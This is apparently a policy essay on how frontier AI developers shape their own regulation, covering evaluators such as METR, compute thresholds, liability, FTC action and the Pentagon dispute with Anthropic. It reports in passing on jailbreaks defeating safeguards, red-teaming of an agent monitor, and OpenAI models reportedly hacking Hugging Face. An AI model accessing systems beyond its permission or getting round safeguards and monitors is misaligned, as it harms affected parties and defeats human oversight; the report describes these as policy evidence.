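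METR is more independent, but it has close links with the companies' policies. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy and advised Anthropic on its first one. It has said it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Its best-known measure, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled person. Developers are now often judged by this measure, although they did not write it.

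### How the biological threshold entered government documents

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, had 24 authors, including academics, think-tank researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It listed four examples of dangerous capabilities: letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation, carrying out extremely powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

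That October, President Biden's executive order on AI defined the models whose developers would have to report to the government. It gave three examples of serious risk: the models might make it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The paper lists the same examples in the same order, but also includes disinformation.

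The resemblance is strong evidence that the paper, or an earlier draft of the same ideas, influenced the order. It is weaker evidence that developers got what they wanted, because most of the paper's authors did not work for a developer, biosecurity researchers had worried about non-experts for years, and the order imposed new duties on the companies. The idea outlasted the order and appears in other documents. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, set its "high" threshold at help for anyone with basic training in a relevant field, and the EU's Code of Practice refers to lowering barriers to entry for malicious actors.

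None of these documents specifies how much help from a model is too much. Developers have had to decide that themselves, often by comparing how people perform with and without the model. In a small trial that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants' plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored an average of 25% without the model and 63% with it. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and applied stronger safeguards.

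The result depends heavily on the trial's design. If the control group had included better-trained people and scored 40%, the same 63% would have been only 1.6 times as high. Choosing different tasks, giving participants less time or marking the plans more strictly can also change the result. Governments adopted the idea of a threshold for non-experts, but the company running the trial made most of the choices that determined whether its model crossed the threshold.

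### What government testers can do themselves

Developers have a good argument for helping to write the tests. They know how to get the best performance out of a model, and a tester who doesn't may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. They can also supply a version without the usual refusals, so that testers can see what an attacker might achieve after defeating the safeguards. Tests designed without regard to such details could be useless or needlessly slow.

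OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with developers. Khan replies that this isn't necessary, since the government could acquire the model access, methods and staff it lacks. She adds that a body free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most. If the standards are binding, a formal process with public comments and published reasons would give outsiders a chance to object.

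Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. Much of the information needed to recognize a dangerous conversation about nuclear weapons is classified. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had given it a list of warning signs, which the two used to develop a filter that separated harmful from harmless conversations with 96% accuracy in early tests. In biology and cybersecurity, Britain's AI Security Institute has built its own tests and hired specialists. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined.

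Testers do not need a developer's permission to evaluate open models, because anyone can download the weights. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI chose the tests and the comparison itself, but it may have been biased too, since the administration had asked it to assess Chinese competitors.

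Closed models are harder to examine. A government can buy access to a released model like any other customer, but the developer can refuse to provide the version without safeguards, or a model it is still training or using only internally. Even with more engineers, testers would need the developer's consent or a legal right of access, such as the AI Office's power to evaluate models.

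## Control of information, experts and research

Developers can influence rules even without lobbying. Officials need to know what frontier models can do, how fast they are improving and how to measure their dangers, and much of that knowledge exists only inside the companies. Dickinson observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek help from firms with an interest in the answer.

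### What experts and news reports can show

The 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 talked about this kind of influence at least as much as about lobbying. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda by influencing which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned industry's hold on academic research, and nine mentioned how companies manage information. Seven mentioned the prestige of people in the industry, and seven mentioned the industry's influence on the media.

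These figures show which channels knowledgeable observers had noticed. They do not measure how well each channel works, since observers may mention an obvious channel that achieves little and leave out a less visible one. The interviews also did not link any channel to a particular clause in a rule.

Birhane and colleagues counted 249 cases in news articles. Many fell under "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. A company that breaks a copyright rule does not necessarily influence later rules, so the total does not measure influence on AI rules.

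The articles also covered only the AI Act negotiations and three AI summits, when companies and reporters were unusually active, so the study cannot show how common these tactics are at other times. In University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers say they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and the public's loss of influence. The researchers' list of 27 capture patterns is more useful than the count, because investigators can look for the effects of a single pattern, such as officials moving to AI companies.

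### What companies write in public comments

US federal agencies usually invite written comments from the public on rules they are considering. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-resourced companies can gain control of this process by submitting more technical material than anyone else can check, which she calls information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 40 federal consultations on AI.

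The researchers collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after dropping short and duplicate ones. A language model then extracted every citation, and the researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They adjusted for comment length when comparing commenters.

Companies included fewer citations in their comments than any other kind of organisation. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as company comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. Companies cited mainly websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did, and Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which associations make the legal case for their members.

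Companies were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. But when companies cited their own research, 64% of those citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence, at least in public comments. They are weaker evidence about frontier developers, because the business category covers companies of every kind. Also, if a developer tells an agency how often its filters fail, that one uncited sentence may be more informative than twenty references to material that is already public. The study did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, and many of the consultations have not led to a rule.

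### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In the public version of an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

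The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate of 1.97, which is less than 2, but a legislator who read only that sentence would probably have imagined a comfortable margin. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attached consequences to a doubling in the pace of progress, a threshold the company said in November that it had met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

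The public knows about the gap because Anthropic gave METR access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees inside the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for the analysis for free.

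In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

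Readers of the public version therefore have to take much on trust. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. An index of test scores gave 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the difference, but outsiders cannot use the redacted evidence to choose between them. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

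Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A description of what makes research faster could help every competitor speed up, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic. But Anthropic could give the same reason for redacting evidence that embarrassed it, and only Anthropic and METR can tell which kind of material was removed.

METR's record so far suggests that it is not gentle with companies, even though its access depends on their goodwill. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with vague questions. Anthropic then gave METR more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also had few redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The heavy redactions concerned the speed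 of research, the subject on which disclosure could hurt companies most and would arguably be most informative to governments.

### A threshold that legislators could not check

Legislators set the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the American frontier laws without knowing how much computing power most leading models used, because developers keep the figures secret. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models were below the threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that many were well below the threshold.

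Whether a law covers a model depends on which computing the law counts. California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a company cannot reset the count by releasing an improved version of an old model. New York and Illinois follow the same template. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations and counts all computing meant to improve a model before release, including computing used to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition does not mention.

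Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for the first stage of training, 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data. If California leaves out the synthetic data, the total is 8 × 10²⁵ and the model doesn't need the state's release report. The European method includes the synthetic data, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which would exceed even the American threshold.

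*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it close to California's method of counting compute. Many Claude models therefore probably fall outside the parts of SB 53 that apply to individual models, though the EU's lower threshold may still cover them. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. If that guess is right, the state laws still cover the models that matter most, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

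The gap may also widen. In its account of the disclosure, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶.

Anthropic supported SB 53 with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which it called a starting point, and has proposed 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This reasoning makes sense, since a lower threshold adds nothing to a rival's duties if its models already use 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but Anthropic does not know its rivals' figures either. The proposal appears to go against the company's narrow interest, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing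 a number that competitors keep secret. Still, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced their bill with the 10²⁶ threshold in July, more than four months before they could have seen this evidence.

Developers have also proposed most of the possible replacements. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs limit themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning (lower is better). Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) argues that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to the figures in 机器之心's account, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149. A minimum loss of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns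 that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost.

Kaplan would track loss alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and the extent to which AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three more measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are sensible, but a regulator that adopted any of them would rely on a concept that one developer designed and data that only developers hold.

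### People who move and aides who travel

Governments learn much of what they know about frontier models from the people they hire. In 2024, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Geoffrey Irving went from Google DeepMind to Britain's institute as chief scientist. People also move from government to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Dean Ball went from the White House science office to OpenAI.

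A government that refused to hire from developers would have few people who had ever tested a frontier model. But officials who hope for a job in the industry may go easy on it, and the evidence from other agencies is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and three colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because a strong record made them more attractive to employers. There are no comparable data on AI officials. A CAISI tester who judges one company's model is probably more like a patent examiner, who decides alone on individual applications, than a lawyer on a large public case.

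Companies can also invite officials to visit them. In May 2026, the ITI Institute, a nonprofit arm of the technology trade group ITI, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. The aides met executives from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026). They included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Under House rules, an organisation that employs lobbyists can generally pay only for short trips, but a separate nonprofit can sponsor longer ones.

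Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act, which ITI praised for overriding state laws. The trip probably had little influence on the draft, which ran to 269 pages and must have been nearly finished before the aides left. The trip is more likely to affect later work, because an aide with a technical question about an amendment now knows whom to call at Google and may not know anyone at a consumer group who could answer it.

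### Who pays for the research

Officials can turn to universities for independent advice, but many AI researchers have ties to the industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. It also cites a study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that most of the computer science faculty it examined had at some point worked for or received money from a large technology company. That study covered only four prominent universities, where such ties are probably more common than elsewhere.

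In medicine, where researchers can compare many studies of similar products, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results. This does not mean that any given sponsored finding is false, and AI safety has no equivalent comparison yet. Companies may have a more immediate effect on which subjects academics study, because they can provide or withhold the computing power and model access that academics need.

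Readers should at least be told about authors' industry ties. Casper and colleagues found that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that urged a high standard of evidence for far-reaching rules, did not list the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One was a vice president at Meta, and the other four had co-founded AI or data companies. The article later added a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

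### When a demand for evidence becomes a reason to wait

Casper and colleagues argue that if legislators wait for evidence before regulating, that evidence may never be collected, because companies do not have to produce it until legislators act. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong, and no law required one. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. They want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document risks and report incidents.

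Their opponents include people with no obvious stake in delay. Several members of Congress from California objected to SB 1047, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from superhuman AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are major donors to Leading the Future, wants no new rules until it is clear what risk AI adds to that of existing software. Mistaken rules do harm, and a government that acted on every imaginable danger would ban a lot of useful technology.

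The two sides are closer on disclosure than their language suggests. The 2024 article also called for incident reporting and outside evaluation. Fei-Fei Li, one of the five authors with unlisted ties, later co-led the expert group whose recommendations became the basis of SB 53, a law that mainly requires developers to disclose information. The two sides disagree about stronger measures, such as a ban on dangerous releases, where conclusive evidence might come only when the disaster happens. Comparing calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's words is a weak argument here, because people with good reasons to doubt a risk would say similar things. A stronger argument would be that the company asking for proof has relevant evidence it has not released.

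*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use protective techniques to steer regulation as well as to reduce harm. For example, a firm may train on synthetic data and then argue that privacy law no longer applies. As Tran and colleagues summarise the argument, technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour the companies. The paper analyses how techniques can function in law, but does not measure how often companies use them this way or whether officials are persuaded. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens may work well and still give its developer an argument against outside tests. The sensible response is to test the filter, because its existence does not prove that the model is safe or that the company is acting in bad faith.

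### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Independent testing has the best record. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. They needed access to find these, because no one could have identified them from OpenAI's published documents.

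Anthropic now gives METR "employee-like access", and is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can redact what they write. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so the field cannot develop standards if the public has only an evaluator's private judgement to go on. Other researchers need to see the evidence to find mistakes in it.

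When information is too dangerous to publish, a public authority with the right to read the full file could still review it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. A subpoena would answer a single question, while a standing right of access would also let officials notice when a company's private estimates began to differ from its public ones. The authority would need secure computers, and staff who could understand the material without asking the company to explain it.

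Publishing officials' contacts with companies is cheaper, and it can reveal an imbalance that does not appear in formal comments. A 2011 study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined about 90 American rules on toxic air pollution. Before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals, industry had contacted it more than a hundred times as often as public interest groups had. The researchers could count these contacts only because the agency had recorded them. Nobody can make a similar count for the White House testing framework. However, disclosure did not correct the imbalance at the agency, and a group that learns about a meeting afterwards can no longer take part in it.

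Governments can also pay groups that challenge companies to take part in regulatory decisions. California compensates groups that make a "substantial contribution" to decisions on electricity and telephone rates, which lets them hire lawyers and economists to question a utility's figures. Daniel Schwarcz studied similar programmes in American insurance regulation for *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Carpenter and Moss, and concluded that well-designed ones can give consumers real influence. Programmes like California's work partly because a utility must open its accounts to its challengers. Civil society groups already cite more than twice as much evidence as companies in comments on AI. Funding would let them attend more meetings and hire engineers, but those engineers would also need to see the developers' data.

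## Constraints that developers do not write

Someone who sues an AI developer can ask a judge to make it hand over the redacted parts of its safety reports, along with its employees' emails. That right comes from general law. A developer can lobby to change it, but many other people and businesses rely on it and would resist.

### Negligence and product liability

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. It can also be liable for a product with a defective design or inadequate warnings. The injured person or a relative brings the case, and a judge or jury decides how much care was reasonable. The company's safety framework may serve as evidence, but the company cannot determine what counts as reasonable care by amending it.

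The best-known suits concern chatbots and vulnerable users. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Courts have not yet resolved whether a chatbot counts as a product. A federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed in May 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

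Lawsuits can change a product long before a verdict. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. Within days the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT, though it may already have been working on them.

Liability is weaker against a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm, and a $2 billion safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard is worth $5 billion to society. But if the developer has only $100 billion to lose, the safeguard saves it $1 billion in expected damages, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

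Some developers have sought protection from even this much liability. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they published safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it, and the state enacted SB 315 instead. In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers that publish certain technical documents when a doctor, lawyer or other professional relies on their AI and makes a mistake. The FRONTIER Act protects licensed verifiers but not developers.

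Other drafts would expand liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat wants to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Negligence is mostly state law, so an injured person could lose more from a broadly worded override than they gain from the new duty.

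### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The Justice Department prosecutes offenders, and victims who lose at least $5,000 can usually sue.

This law is hard to apply to the break-ins of summer 2026. The Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models "inadvertently" hacked Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. A model is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that someone at the company intended the access. That would be hard if the access was an accident, but easier if employees had noticed an intrusion and let it continue, or had repeated a test from which they knew a model was likely to escape.

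Officials have so far relied mainly on other powers. California sued OpenAI for public nuisance. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that in October the president's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, announced that all developers must report incidents immediately and fix them.

The Act still gives developers a reason to isolate their tests from the internet. Security researchers have long sought an exemption for good-faith testing, and since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges over it. A developer might claim the same protection, but the policy covers only testing designed to avoid harm, and it does not stop a victim from suing. The proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June concern new safety duties rather than this statute.

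### Securities law

A company that sells shares to the public must not mislead investors about anything material. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a company that does, and people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $80 each, and the price drops to $60 when investors learn that a safety claim in its filing was false. Investors could seek up to $2 billion in damages, far more than California's penalty for a violation of SB 53. The company would owe less if it could show that part of the drop had other causes.

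This risk was especially serious for Anthropic's November filing because a 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts that turn out to be wrong, but not those in an initial public offering. Anthropic's statement about its threshold for AI-accelerated research rested on a forecast, so the company had good reason to word it carefully. Now that its shares trade publicly, its later forecasts can receive more protection.

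A developer preparing to sell shares must also satisfy several audiences, and investors' lawyers can compare what it told each one. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest capabilities in that area. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe.

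Securities law punishes companies for deceiving investors, not for releasing dangerous products, so a company can warn investors that its model might cause a catastrophe and then release it. Developers would find the law hard to rewrite because every listed company and large investor has a stake in it, but enforcement is easier to change. In September 2025, the SEC said that requiring shareholders to use private arbitration would no longer be a reason to delay a company's offering. Such a requirement can make it harder for shareholders to sue as a group.

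### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On October 14, 2026, it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed this. Curi's source said that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing, and that the agency planned to make executives testify.

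The request for marketing material matters because a safety promise can also be a sales claim. If a company tells customers that it tests every model in a certain way but does not, the FTC could call the statement deceptive even though the promise was voluntary. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It typically obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, which could prevent the company from revising its promise. It can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order.

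A developer may find it easier to influence the FTC's priorities than to influence the statute. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so the investigation may depend partly on the company's relations with the White House.

State attorneys general can act independently of the FTC. Eight of them sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, accusing the company of misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed separately but used the same counsel and much of the same text. OpenAI would have to win or settle each case, and a friendlier FTC could not end any of them.

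### Export controls

The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Deliberate violations can lead to prison. Congress exempted these decisions from the usual public comment process and from most court review, and the department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. A rule can therefore bind a developer almost overnight. In June 2026, for example, the department made Anthropic take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

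The same discretion lets companies bargain. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and limited chip exports to many countries. Nvidia attacked the rule and Anthropic broadly supported it. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

Nvidia also won relief for its H20 chip, which the government had stopped it from selling to China in April 2025. In July, days after Jensen Huang met Trump, Nvidia said officials had promised to grant licences. The government was negotiating with China over trade at the time, so the meeting may not have been decisive. But the reversal took three months and required no vote in Congress.

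### The Pentagon as a customer

In July 2025, the Defense Department agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), these limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a use by technical means.

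That autumn, the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

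The department made the designation under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explains in an appeal brief, and the courts have split. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although the department was free to choose another vendor. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, 2–1. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider and was still waiting on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to do so.

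Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the value of the contract. But the Justice Department told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note by the law firm Wiley. If Anthropic's figure is right, some customers may have left as a precaution rather than because the law required it.

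In this case, government pressure worked against a safety limit that a developer had written. The department had a serious argument, since voters can remove the officials who direct the military but not the executives of an AI company. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. The remaining disagreement is over the consequences of refusing. A penalty that also drives away a company's other customers is harder to plan for than the loss of a contract. Anthropic told the appeals court that the ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

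### The reported request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether all the labs complied. The NSA disputed such reports on December 8 (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

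In their joint statement of December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The statement did not mention any request for a pause, but the companies could use that argument to politely decline one.

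The companies restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described new attacks in July on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher, but those attacks did not affect any system in use. Careful researchers might have withheld the later findings without any pressure, so the secrecy is not good evidence that the NSA changed what the companies did.

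An informal request carries no penalty of its own, but the NSA also decides which models the White House testing framework covers. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, so a developer with a model awaiting review has a reason to cooperate. Outsiders have no text they can use to judge whether the request was lawful or sensible.

### Why a company might want a rule it cannot change

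The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by limiting their own choices. A promise is persuasive only if others expect the promiser to keep it. Schelling gave the example of a company's right to be sued, which is valuable because few people would lend to or sign a contract with a company they could not take to court. A liability shield could similarly harm a developer by giving customers less reason to believe its safety claims.

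Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied similar reasoning to governments in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). English kings found it hard to borrow because they could change the terms afterwards, as Charles II did when he suspended many debt payments in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent for such changes. Government debt rose from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, which North and Weingast took as evidence that lenders now trusted the state. Other economic historians are less sure, because interest rates stayed high for decades and rose in wartime.

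A promise binds a company when breaking it carries a serious penalty and the company cannot easily remove that penalty. A safety framework that the board can easily amend does not meet the second condition, however large the penalty for breaking it.

Competition gives developers a reason to want such a rule. Suppose two developers can each test a model for a month or rush its release. If both test, each earns 8, and if both rush, each earns 5. If only one rushes, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Whatever the other does, each earns more by rushing, so both rush and earn 5. A fine of 4 for rushing reverses this. Rushing now earns 6 against a rival that tests and 1 against a rival that rushes, while testing still earns 8 and 2. Both developers therefore test, and each earns 8 instead of 5 without paying the fine.

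Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. The solution works only if the fine applies to every serious competitor, and an American law might not apply to Chinese competitors.

OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September request included independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment. That month the company backed a measure to require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI may want protection from rivals that would skip these steps. It may also want to displace state laws, burden smaller competitors or reassure investors.

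The details of a proposal can help distinguish these motives. A company seeking a real commitment should accept evaluators it does not choose, penalties larger than the gain from a breach, and a rule that its lobbyists would struggle to weaken. Heavy spending on influence undermines the last condition. If others believe a developer can get a law changed whenever it becomes inconvenient, they have less reason to rely on its promise to obey that law.

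### The five questions applied to eleven constraints

The table is written from the perspective of a large American developer planning for the year starting in December 2026. An asterisk marks a placement that depends on judgement, usually about politics or how officials will use their discretion.

| Constraint | Who wrote it? | Who can change it, and how fast? | Who measures compliance? | Who can punish a breach? | What does leaving cost? | Placing and reason |
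|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
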